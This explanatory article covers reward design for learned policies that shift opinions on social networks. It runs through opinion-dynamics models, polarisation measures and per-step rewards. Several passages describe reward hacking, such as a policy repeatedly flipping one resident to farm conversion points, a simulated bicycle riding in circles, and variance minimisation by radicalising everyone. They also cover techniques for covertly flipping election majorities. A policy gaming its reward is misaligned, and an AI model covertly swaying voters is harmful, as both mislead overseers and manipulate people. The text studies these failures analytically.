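# Designing the reward for a learned policy that intervenes in a polarised network

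## Opinions, networks and learned intervention policies

A learned intervention policy is a computer program that has learned by trial and error how to act on a social network to change the opinions people express there. At each step it observes the state of the network, chooses one action, such as recommending a post to someone or suggesting that two strangers follow each other, and receives a score. Over many runs it comes to favour the actions that have brought high scores, so its behaviour depends heavily on how its designer computes the score.

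Some planners want to reduce political polarisation, and others want more people to take the bus to work. Researchers also study adversaries who want to increase polarisation, since the same mathematics applies. Nearly all of this work is done in simulation, where a formula represents each person. Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics*, found few studies on live platforms, largely because realistic experiments need access to the platform's internal systems.

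### A network with two camps

Here, a social network is a set of people and the ties between pairs of them. Each tie has a weight that represents how much one person's opinion influences the other's. On a platform, the weight might reflect how often one person's posts appear in the other's feed. Ties can be mutual, as in friendship, or one-way, as in following.

An opinion is a number from −1 to +1. The two ends are the extreme positions on some question, 0 is neutral, and the distance from 0 gives the strength of the view. (Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1 instead.)

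*Network polarization filter bubbles and echo chambers* (Interian, Marzo and colleagues, 2023) defines polarisation by ties alone, as tightly connected groups with weak connections between them. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also considers opinions, describing distinct, often opposing camps with little middle ground and few ties bridging them. The usual test case combines divided ties with opposing opinions. *PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a system that learns whom to moderate, is trained on networks made of two camps of roughly equal size, with dense ties inside each camp and sparse ties between them. In the basic version, everyone in one camp starts with an opinion of +1 and everyone in the other starts at −1.

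### How opinions move

In the voter model, each person holds one of two opinions, and at every step a randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen neighbour. In a finite network, everyone eventually holds the same opinion. But *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) showed that a few people on each side who never change their minds can prevent both unanimity and a lasting majority.

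The voter model has no room for lukewarm opinions, or for a gap between what people think and what they let others see. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, has both, and most research on interventions uses it. Each person i has an innate opinion sᵢ, which is private and never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which is public and, as *Countering Election Sway* (2025) puts it, changes under peer pressure. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, write the update rule as

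zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

where j runs over the person's neighbours and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie. In words, people average their own innate opinion, which counts once, with what their neighbours express, each neighbour counting in proportion to the tie. Someone whose ties add up to 1 gives the innate opinion half the say. Someone whose ties add up to 9 gives it a tenth.

Without the innate term the rule becomes repeated averaging, an older model due to Morris DeGroot, and under fairly general conditions everybody ends up agreeing. The innate opinion stops this, because it pulls each person back at every step. Bindel and colleagues also give the rule a second reading. At each update a person picks the opinion that minimises

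(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

which is the cost of departing from one's own belief plus the cost of standing apart from one's neighbours. The expressed opinion is the compromise.

If everyone keeps updating, the expressed opinions settle at a unique equilibrium, z. When ties are two-way, z solves (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix and L, the Laplacian, has each person's total tie weight on its diagonal and the negatives of the tie weights elsewhere. A designer can therefore compute the final opinions without simulating the conversation.

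The smallest interesting case has two people, with innate opinions +1 and −1 and a tie of weight 1 between them. Their expressed opinions are in equilibrium when z₁ = (1 + z₂)/2 and z₂ = (−1 + z₁)/2, which gives z₁ = +1/3 and z₂ = −1/3. If both people start by expressing their innate opinions and update at the same time, the first person's expressed opinion runs +1, 0, +1/2, +1/4, +3/8 and so on, alternating above and below 1/3 as it converges. The second person's expressed opinion is the negative of the first's at every step. An observer who reads only their posts would think the two had moved most of the way towards each other, although their innate opinions are still +1 and −1.

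The two expressed opinions add up to zero, as the innate ones do. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) shows that, in this version of the model, the expressed opinions at equilibrium always have the same total as the innate ones, although an individual's expressed and innate opinions may differ. A planner who can only rearrange two-way ties therefore cannot shift the average opinion, but can change the spread of opinions and push particular people across a threshold.

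The result fails once people differ in how firmly they hold to their own views. In the more general form of the model each person has a stubbornness aᵢ between 0 and 1, and updates by

zᵢ ← aᵢsᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ

with the weights on neighbours adding up to 1. If one person has stubbornness 1 and all the others have stubbornness 0, then in a network where influence can travel from anyone to anyone, the whole population ends up expressing that one person's opinion.

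In *Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks*, Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas (2017) used the basic model to separate the effect of ties from the effect of opinions. Each of their three networks had 20 people, ten with innate opinion −1 and ten with +1, and they measured polarisation at equilibrium as the average squared distance of expressed opinions from neutral. With ties placed at random, polarisation was 0.03. With two dense groups of ten, few ties between them and a different opinion in each, it was 0.30. When they kept those ties but assigned the opinions at random, it fell back to 0.03. Dense groups therefore produce this kind of polarisation only when the division between them matches the division of opinion.

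Interventions designed with the Friedkin-Johnsen model assume that contact draws people together, because in that model a neighbour's opinion can only attract. Miyauchi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and others, which used Twitter data and found that exposure to opposing views can increase political polarisation. The basic model has no term for that reaction, so a policy trained on it gets no experience with people who react that way.

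### What an intervention can change

Most interventions in this literature amount to changing one of the quantities in the update rule.

Neutralising an opinion is the most direct intervention. Matakos and colleagues distinguish moderating someone's innate opinion, which they imagine happening through education, from giving someone an incentive to express a neutral view in public. The first sets sᵢ to 0 and the second holds zᵢ at 0. If the second person in the pair above has their innate opinion set to 0, the expressed opinions become +2/3 and +1/3. If that person's expressed opinion is held at 0 instead, they become +1/2 and 0. In both cases the first person moves further from neutral, because the second no longer expresses an opposing opinion, and polarisation rises, from 1/9 to 5/18 in the first case and to 1/8 in the second. Moderating one person can therefore make a network more polarised,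 which is one reason why choosing targets takes some care.

Adding a link gives a positive weight to a tie that did not exist. Bindel and colleagues give an example in which opinions range from 0 to 1. A crowd of people with innate opinion 0 all follow one celebrity, who has innate opinion 1 and follows nobody. The crowd's expressed opinions settle at 1/2 and the celebrity's stays at 1. If the celebrity then follows a single member of the crowd, the celebrity's expressed opinion drops to 2/3 and everyone in the crowd drops to 1/3, including the people the celebrity still does not follow.

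Changing exposure alters the weights of existing ties without adding or removing any, as when a platform shows one friend's posts more often and another's less. Kühne, De Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design*, adjusted such weights in problems with 3 million variables, built on data from Reddit and the publication database DBLP. Some versions of the problem also fix each person's total attention, so giving more to one source means giving less to another.

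Recommending a single post fits the basic model less neatly, but one can treat it as a brief increase in the weight of one tie. A growing number of simulations avoid this approximation by replacing the averaging formula with large language models that play the users and read and write actual text. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes several that include recommendation algorithms. In one of them, *PolicySim* (2026), a policy learns which interventions to make on the simulated platform.

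### Learning which action to take

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by acting and receiving scores. The terms used in reinforcement learning apply quite directly to networks.

The state is the information the policy uses to choose an intervention. It typically includes the ties, any known opinions, and a record of past interventions. Liao and colleagues point out that neutralising an opinion leaves the ties unchanged, so the network's structure alone does not show whom the policy has already selected. Nor does a current opinion of 0, since the person may be naturally moderate or the policy may have moderated them earlier. Liao and colleagues' system therefore stores each person's original opinion and marks the people it has selected.

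An action is one intervention of the kinds above: recommend this post, add that link, change this exposure, neutralise that opinion. After the action, opinions move, perhaps all the way to a new equilibrium, and the policy receives a reward, a single number. The return is the total reward over one run. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

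where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The policy is the rule that leads from a state to an action, and training adjusts it to make the expected return as large as possible.

The discount factor γ can determine what sort of campaign the policy learns, even when the network stays the same. Suppose one plan wins over a popular figure at once and collects rewards of 2, 0 and 0, while another spends two steps building links between the camps and collects 0, 0 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the slow plan has a return of 2.43 and beats the quick one, which has a return of 2. With γ = 0.5, the slow plan's return falls to 0.75, so the quick plan is better.

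The equilibrium is the solution of a set of linear equations, so the effect of a given intervention is easy to predict. The reason to learn a policy is that finding the best intervention is often hard. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 people out of 1,000, and many versions of the problem have no known shortcut that always works. Matakos and colleagues proved that choosing whom to moderate is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer to every such problem in a reasonable time as networks grow. Bindel and colleagues proved the same for several versions of choosing which links to add. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) reports the same result for choosing whose expressed opinion to convert to +1 to maximise the total.

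However, hardness alone is only a moderate reason to use learning. For that last problem, as Miyauchi and colleagues explain, the obvious greedy method (convert whoever helps most, then repeat) always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. If the planner changes innate opinions and wants the highest sum, there is an exact and fairly quick method. Maximising the number of people whose expressed opinion clears a threshold is harder. That problem is at least as hard to approximate, up to a constant factor, as finding the densest group of a given size in a network, for which no known algorithm has a useful guarantee. An opinion share, the fraction of people on the favoured side of a threshold, is a count of this kind.

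Speed is a more practical argument for a learned policy. Greedy methods that try every candidate must recompute the equilibrium for each one. On simulated networks of 400 to 500 people, the greedy method that Liao and colleagues used for comparison took about 125,000 seconds (roughly a day and a half), while their trained policy took about 210 seconds.

A planner may also lack reliable information about influence weights and innate opinions. Borkar and Reiffers-Masson (2019), in *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning*, consider a planner with a limited budget who does not know the influence weights and can only observe who consults whom. Their algorithms use those observations to estimate how much each person's influence is worth and shift the budget accordingly. Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Opinion Maximization*, note that planners often estimate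 innate opinions from surveys, past behaviour or other proxies, all of which contain errors that can seriously weaken a plan. For example, if a planner can set everyone's stubbornness and trusts the estimates completely, the best plan is to give all influence to the single person with the highest estimated innate opinion, so a mistake about that person spoils the whole result.

Learning does not remove this difficulty. A policy trained in a simulator encounters only the weights and opinions the designer chose. It can work without knowing the real ones only to the extent that training covered a suitable range, or that it can keep learning from observation afterwards. Liao and colleagues leave noisy and missing information to future work.

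The same designer must also supply the reward. The true goal is what the designer wants for the population, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the measurable number that the policy learns to maximise instead. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward without advancing the true goal, or while harming it.

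## Stating the goal and choosing an opinion measure

Suppose a city plans to turn a row of parking spaces into a bus lane and wants an intervention policy that will improve opinion of the plan. This could mean several things. The city may want more support so that the lane draws fewer complaints, or it may need a majority because residents will vote on the plan. It may mostly want drivers and bus passengers to stop hating each other. Or it may want residents to understand what the lane would cost and whom it would help, and would accept whatever they then decide. A single opinion score could be mistaken for a measure of any of these goals, but a policy that raises the score may serve one goal and do nothing for the others.

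### What the planner might want

Increasing support and winning a majority are different goals. A resident whose opinion moves from −0.9 to −0.2 becomes a much milder opponent but still votes no, while a small shift from −0.1 to +0.1 changes a resident's vote. *Countering Election Sway* starts from an election split 50.1% to 49.9% between two parties. In an election that close, a few people with opinions near zero decide the result, regardless of how strongly everyone else feels.

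A reward based on a vote also has to specify which opinion determines the vote. Research on flipping majorities applies the threshold to expressed opinions, which assumes that people vote in line with the opinions they express. In a secret ballot, some may instead follow their innate opinions, which peer pressure does not change.

Hostility towards people is different from a position on a bus lane. Political scientists call hostility between political camps affective polarisation, and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate their own party and the other party from 0 to 100. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap between the two ratings. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, they used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some participants kept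 the platforms' usual ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, compassionate posts, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from credible outlets.

The gap shrank by an average of 1.5 points across the five alternatives, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States. The effect is small, and support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so a planner who rewarded a smaller gap could in principle achieve it entirely by making people like their own party less.

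No variable in the Friedkin-Johnsen model represents this feeling. Two neighbours with opinions of +0.8 and −0.9 may get on better than two at +0.1 and −0.1.

Less hostility does not imply better information either. The ranking that added news was one of only two that significantly reduced hostility on their own, but Stray and colleagues found no improvement in news knowledge from any ranking.

Some researchers use deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as a standard of informed opinion. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared four such polls with conversations between people and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans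 and assigned each to one of six language models. Most participants discussed policy proposals from the polls, which covered 65 proposals in total, while a control group discussed travel.

Across the proposals, the chats tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. However, the standard deviation of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the chats. The rise did not differ significantly from the control group's, so the policy discussions may not have caused it. A designer who treated a narrower spread of opinion as the sign of a better-informed public would therefore score the deliberative polls positively and the chats negatively.

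### Whether the planner may choose a side

Rewarding an opinion share means favouring one side, and one objection is that nobody who runs a platform has the standing to choose that side. Hewitt and colleagues gather three worries from philosophy and political theory. Large-scale influence could carry a political bias and shift the balance of support undemocratically. It could move people without regard to the truth, crowding out influences that do track it. And it could undermine people's ability to form their own views, by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. A policy trained on an opinion share is open to all three, because its reward favours one side and is the same for a misleading post as for an accurate one if both win over the same people.

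Persuasion can be legitimate, as when a city campaigns openly for its bus lane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much of the influence of AI-generated content as benign or even beneficial, and reserves the word "manipulation" for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. By that standard, a platform that quietly reorders feeds to build support for the bus lane is manipulating people, while a city that hands out signed leaflets is not, even if both shift the same people's opinions by the same amount. An opinion measure gives the two the same score because it does not record how anyone's opinion changed.

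Researchers who study majorities mostly don't address which side to favour. *Rewiring the Majority* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding links can flip a majority. It calls opinions on the target side "favorable" and adds that the term carries no normative judgement. *Countering Election Sway* presents its methods as a way to learn how to protect elections. Leaving the choice of side unjustified is reasonable when the aim is to understand an attack, but a designer who means to deploy a policy has to justify it.

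Researchers who work on depolarisation say they are not choosing an opinion for people to hold. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) aims for "conflict transformation", which means making conflict more constructive without suppressing it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, advocates of "bridging" systems, which reward content that appeals across a divide, likewise deny any wish to create homogeneity or interfere with the substance of civic debates. To fit this goal, Stray and colleagues measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, and did not count movement towards a particular policy as success.

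This is a good answer when the goal is to reduce hostility, but it does not cover every quantity called polarisation. A planner can reduce the polarisation of opinions by shifting only the opinions of people who oppose the bus lane, which amounts to persuasion for one side.

Hewitt and colleagues accept one-sided movement in opinion if the process behind it is fair, because people who disagree about a bus lane may still agree that balanced materials and open discussion are a legitimate way to change minds. They concede that somebody has to select the materials, and that this standard of fairness comes from Western liberal democratic traditions. They also do not suggest using their benchmark as an optimisation target. A chatbot could produce the same shifts as a deliberative poll by different means, so a policy trained to match those shifts might not learn to deliberate.

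Another option is to limit how much a system may change people in any direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing the preferences people would be expected to have under a given policy with those they would have under a baseline policy, then capping both the total divergence and the change at each step. These caps protect individuals from large or sudden shifts, but they protect a close vote less, because a few very small shifts can decide it.

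### Six measures on ten people

Suppose ten residents express opinions on the bus lane. Four are at +0.8, three at −0.1 and three at −0.9, and anyone above 0 counts as a supporter. The city is considering three plans.

- Plan A moves the middle three from −0.1 to +0.1.
- Plan B moves the three firm opponents from −0.9 to −0.2.
- Plan C does the same as plan A, but also drives the firm opponents from −0.9 to −1.0.

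| Measure | Start | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supporters | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Median | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Polarisation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement | 4.35 | 4.47 | 2.46 | 5.10 |

The share of supporters depends only on which side of the threshold each person is on, so plans A and C tie at 70% and plan B achieves nothing. The share is 100% whenever everyone is above the threshold, even if all ten residents are at +0.01 and none of them cares much about the bus lane. It is zero whenever nobody is above the threshold, whether the residents are mildly doubtful or furious.

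The median is the middle opinion when all opinions are sorted, or the average of the middle two if the number of people is even. As Biondi and colleagues point out, it shows which side of a threshold holds the majority, and a few extreme opinions barely affect it. With an even number of people, however, the median can fall on one side when the vote is a tie. For example, five residents at −0.1 and five at +0.8 have a median of +0.35. To push the median to its maximum of +1, a planner needs just over half the population at +1 and can leave everyone else at −1.

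The mean is the sum of the opinions divided by the number of people. It is highest when everyone is at +1 and lowest when everyone is at −1. It changes with how far opinions move, whether or not they change sides, so plan B does best on it without winning a single vote. A mean near zero is hard to interpret because it could come from ten neutral residents or from five at each extreme.

The gap between the mean and median opinion can be wide in networks built from real data. For one network of 3,902 social media users, *Countering Election Sway* reports a median of 0.85 and a mean of 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. For another, of 1,610 users, the median is 0.09 and the mean is 0.49. In both networks, the innate opinions are all 0 or 1. The gap is probably wide because two camps of nearly equal size put the mean close to the centre, while the median lies inside whichever camp is slightly larger.

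The result also depends heavily on who is counted. A version of the 3,902-user network that contains only follow ties has 1,441 users and a median opinion of 0.16, which puts its majority on the opposite side from the full network's. A designer who wants to win a city vote but measures the opinions of a platform's users has the same problem, because the users are not the electorate.

Polarisation, the average squared distance from neutral, starts at (4 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, or about 0.50. Squaring gives much more weight to people far from neutral, so the middle three contribute almost nothing. Plan A does not change polarisation, since −0.1 and +0.1 are equally far from zero. Polarisation is lowest when everyone is neutral and highest when everyone is at an extreme, even if it is the same extreme for all of them.

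This measure can give a group that agrees the same polarisation as a divided one, which is odd because Wang and colleagues associate polarisation with several peaks in the distribution of opinions. If ten residents all held an opinion of +0.71, the distribution would have a single peak, but their polarisation would be 0.50, the same as that of the divided ten.

Variance removes this oddity by measuring squared distance from the mean instead of from neutral. The two are related by

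polarisation = variance + mean²

so they nearly coincide when the mean is close to zero, as it is at the start, and separate when opinion leans one way, as in plan B. Some papers use the name polarisation for the variance, or for the variance multiplied by the number of people. Miyauchi and colleagues explain that subtracting the mean is the proper way to handle opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an extreme. Variance is highest when half the population is at each end. It is zero whenever everyone agrees, including when everyone agrees on an extreme. A policy that minimises variance could therefore succeed by turning the whole city into fanatics for the bus lane.

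All the measures so far would stay the same if the residents swapped places in the network. Disagreement depends on the ties because it adds up the squared differences in opinion between linked people. For the figures in the table, each of the middle three has one tie of weight 1 to a supporter at +0.8 and another to a firm opponent, and all other ties join people with the same opinion. Plan A moves the middle three closer to the supporters and further from the opponents, and disagreement rises slightly.

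Disagreement is zero when every linked pair agrees. This can happen even with two camps at opposite extremes, as long as no tie joins them. A planner who can remove ties could therefore reach zero without changing anyone's mind. For a fixed set of ties, disagreement is highest when as much of the tie weight as possible joins people at opposite extremes. An intervention that lowers disagreement may also raise polarisation, and vice versa.

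If the city only wants to win the vote, plans A and C are equally good and plan B does not help. If it wants milder opposition, only plan B helps. Plan C is the most worrying because its share, median and mean are all better than at the start, even though its firm opponents are as hostile to the lane as the scale allows.

### A smooth count of supporters

The share of supporters is awkward to optimise because it does not reflect partial progress. If the middle three move from −0.1 to −0.01, the share does not change. If they then move to +0.01, it jumps by 30 percentage points. Many optimisation methods follow the slope of the measure, which here is zero almost everywhere.

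*Countering Election Sway* and *Rewiring the Majority* get round this by replacing each person's yes or no with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The smooth count of supporters is

S = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(zᵢ − θ)))

where zᵢ is a person's expressed opinion, θ is the threshold and τ is the steepness. Someone far below the threshold adds almost 0, someone exactly on it adds 1/2, and someone far above it adds almost 1. As τ grows, the sum approaches the ordinary count.

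If a person adds p to the count, the count rises with their opinion at a rate of τp(1 − p), where τ is the steepness. With τ = 20, this rate is 5.0 at the threshold, 2.1 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.0009 at a distance of 0.5. A small push therefore raises the count about 5,500 times as much for a person at the threshold as for one half a unit away.

For the ten residents, the smooth count at this steepness starts at 4.36. Plan A raises it to 6.64 and plan B to 4.41. Plan B moves its three people more than three times as far as plan A moves its own, but raises the count by about a fortieth as much. Plan C also reaches 6.64, because driving the firm opponents to −1.0 lowers the count by less than a ten-millionth.

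The steepness of the curve can change which plan wins. At a steepness of 2, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of opinions. Plan A then scores 5.40 and plan B scores 5.88. Biondi and colleagues used a steepness of 20 and *Countering Election Sway* used 25, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 to +1, which is twice as long, the equivalent values are 10 and 12.5. A designer who uses 20 or 25 on the longer scale gets a curve twice as steep as intended.

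*Countering Election Sway* recommends the smooth count only for flipping the median. If the budget is too small for that, maximising the count may not bring the median closer to the threshold. To move the median itself, the paper uses Peter Huber's estimate, the number y that minimises a total penalty over everyone's opinions. Each person's penalty grows with the square of their opinion's distance from y up to a cut-off c, and linearly beyond it, which limits the influence of distant opinions. With c at zero the estimate is the median, and with c very large it is the mean. For the ten residents at the start, a cut-off of 0.05 gives about −0.08, close to the median of −0.1. On most of the real networks in the paper, this method flipped the median with the smallest intervention.

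### When a share becomes a mean

A smooth count is easier to work with, but maximising a share is still hard to approximate. *How Effectively Can We Form Opinions?* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for a planner who can change a limited number of innate opinions, the problem is at least as hard to approximate as finding the densest group of a given size in a network.

A small example shows how the problem becomes one of finding a dense group. Let opinions run from 0 to 1, with the threshold for support at 1/2. A listener with innate opinion 0 follows two sources, each with a tie of weight 1. The sources follow nobody and also start at 0. If the planner moves one source to 1, the listener's expressed opinion rises to 1/3, which is below the threshold. If the planner moves both, it rises to 2/3 and the listener becomes a supporter. Now suppose there are many listeners,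 each following a different pair of sources, and the planner can persuade only 20 sources. The best choice is the 20 that include both sources for the most listeners. If each listener is drawn as a line joining two sources, this is the densest group of 20. Miyauchi and colleagues report that the best known method guarantees a result only within a factor of roughly n^(1/4) of the best, where n is the number of points in the network. For 10,000 points, that factor is about ten.

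Ahmadinejad and colleagues then changed one assumption. Each person i now has a threshold tᵢ of their own, which the planner does not know, and the planner maximises the expected number of people who clear theirs. If every value of tᵢ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, someone with an expressed opinion of 0.7 has a 70% chance of clearing it. In general the chance equals the opinion, so

expected number of supporters = Σᵢ P(tᵢ ≤ zᵢ) = Σᵢ zᵢ

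The expected count is the sum of the opinions, or the mean multiplied by the number of people. In the example, persuading one source now adds 1/3 to the expected number of listeners won over, and persuading the other adds another 1/3, so the planner no longer has to find the right pair.

The sum is easy to maximise because expressed opinions at equilibrium depend linearly on innate ones. Raising one person's innate opinion by a given amount therefore adds the same amount to the total regardless of what else the planner changes. For example, if a celebrity follows nobody and has ten followers, each of whom follows only the celebrity, with a tie of weight 1, then raising the celebrity's innate opinion by 1 adds 1 for the celebrity and 1/2 for each follower, a total of 6. Raising a follower's innate opinion by 1 adds only 1/2. A planner can calculate this effect for each person, multiply it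 by how far that person's innate opinion can still rise, and choose the people with the largest results. When all ties are two-way, the effect is 1 for everybody because the total of expressed opinions equals the total of innate ones, so the best targets are the people with the lowest innate opinions.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues tried the method on networks of about 2,000 people each from Google+, Twitter and Wikipedia. Everyone began with an innate opinion of 0, and the planner set a chosen group to 1. On average, the method produced between 1.47 and 1.72 times as many expected supporters as the best of three standard ways of picking influential people, one of which picks the people with the most ties.

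If each resident's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale from −1 to +1, a resident with opinion z clears it with probability (1 + z)/2. The ten residents then have 5.1 expected supporters at the start, 5.4 under plan A, 6.15 under plan B and 5.25 under plan C. Plan B has the most, although it gains no supporters when the threshold is fixed at 0.

The fixed count, the smooth count and the mean are versions of one formula. Let F(z) be the probability that a person's threshold is at or below z. The expected number of supporters is the sum of F(zᵢ) over everyone. If all thresholds sit at one known point, this sum is the ordinary count. If they are spread evenly over the scale, it is the sum of opinions, apart from a fixed rescaling. If they follow a logistic distribution centred on θ, which resembles a bell curve, it is the smooth count. A steepness of 20 corresponds to thresholds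 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

So a designer can choose among these measures by asking what people do with their opinions. Residents probably need different amounts of enthusiasm before they take the bus, depending on how far they live from a stop and whether they own a car. Their thresholds could plausibly be spread widely over the scale, so the mean opinion is a fair stand-in for the number of riders. In a yes-or-no vote, nearly everyone's threshold should be close to neutral. Treating those thresholds as evenly spread would make the calculation easy, but the designer would then be optimising the mean opinion instead of the number of votes.

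The mean also appears as a vote share in the voter model. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) gives each person a probability of holding the favoured opinion and defines the expected vote share as the average of these probabilities. This share equals the mean because no threshold is applied.

The same expected share can give different chances of winning. If six of ten residents are certain to vote for the bus lane and four are certain to vote against it, the expected share is 60% and the lane is certain to pass. If all ten are undecided and each independently votes for it with probability 0.6, the expected share is still 60%, but the chance of getting at least six votes is only about 63%.

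## Turning the measure into a reward for each step

An opinion measure describes the network at one moment, but a policy takes many actions, and opinions may rise, stall or fall between them. The designer has to decide which readings of the measure count towards the reward. This choice can change which campaign the policy learns, even if the same measure is used.

Suppose the city counts how many of its ten residents support the bus lane. Four do at the start, and the city takes a new reading after each of four actions. An early campaign produces the counts 4, 7, 7, 7, 7. A late one produces 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, and a fading one produces 4, 10, 10, 6, 4. Without discounting, four common rewards give these returns:

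| Reward | Early | Late | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at every step | 28 | 20 | 30 |
| Final level only | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Change since the last step | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Each conversion | 3 | 4 | 6 |

### Levels, endpoints and changes

Let mₜ be the measure after step t, with m₀ the starting value and T the number of steps. Rewarding the level at every step means setting the reward to mₜ, so the return is the average level multiplied by T. The fading campaign has the highest return, although it ends with as many supporters as it started with. That is the right result if every day counts. For example, if each supporter takes the bus once after each reading, the fading campaign produces 30 trips and the early one 28. Goindani and Neville (2020) use this type of reward to counter fake news in *Cluster-Based Social Reinforcement Learning*. They add up a discounted, network-wide reward over all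 steps, and give the number of users exposed to news posts as an example.

If residents vote after the last step, only m_T matters, and the late campaign is best. Borkar and Reiffers-Masson extend this idea to the long run, with a planner that maximises the total opinion the network eventually approaches and ignores everything before that.

A policy rewarded only for the final level gets no feedback until the campaign is over. If it takes 200 actions and then receives one number, it can't easily tell which actions helped. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

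Rewarding the change in the measure since the last step, mₜ − mₜ₋₁, provides feedback after every action. Without discounting, the intermediate levels cancel and the return is m_T − m₀. The policy cannot affect m₀, so campaigns rank in the same order by this return as by the final level.

The designer also has to decide how long to wait before taking each reading. In the Friedkin-Johnsen example, two people have innate opinions of +1 and −1. When a tie joins them, their polarisation falls from 1 to 0 after one update, rises to 1/4 after the next, and eventually settles at 1/9. A reward computed after one update would credit the tie with eliminating polarisation.

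### Paying for each conversion

A designer might instead give the policy 1 point whenever a resident crosses from opposition to support, but without a penalty for crossing back, the policy can earn points by converting the same person repeatedly. Suppose it can win a resident over with one post and put them off with the next. Over 20 steps it can convert that resident ten times and collect 10 points, while a policy that permanently wins over three residents collects 3. Discounting at 0.95 does not fix this, because the ten conversions are still worth about 6.6 points and the three lasting ones at most 3. Even a policy that does nothing would collect points from a resident whose opinion keeps crossing the threshold.

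Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 while training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the program rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen also gives a simple example in which every step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives a total of 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip therefore adds 1, so with no time limit the program gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

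Subtracting a point for every lapse makes the conversion reward equal to conversions minus lapses. Without discounting, a conversion followed by a lapse earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, a lapse one step after the conversion subtracts only 0.95, so the policy still earns 0.05. If the resident lapses after ten steps, the policy earns 0.40.

The extra reward comes from the time the person spent as a supporter. Rearranging the discounted sum of differences gives

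return = (1 − γ)(m₁ + γm₂ + … + γ^(T−2) m_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) m_T − m₀

so discounted differences combine a small reward for the level at each step with a larger one for the final level. A policy still does better to keep a supporter than to flip them, because a lasting conversion earns 1 and endless flipping earns only about 0.51. But when lasting conversions are hard to get, it can earn something from support that disappears before the vote.

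### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give a policy extra feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. When an action leads from state s to state s′, the designer adds

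F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The method is called potential-based shaping.

This reward differs from a plain change in potential only in multiplying the new state's potential by γ, which removes the leftover 0.05. Let the potential be 1 while a particular resident supports the lane and 0 otherwise. Winning the resident over earns 0.95. Losing them one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.95, so the two cancel. If the resident stays for a while first, each step of continued support gives −0.05, and the discounted total is still zero when they lapse.

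Over a run of n steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, and the added rewards come to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

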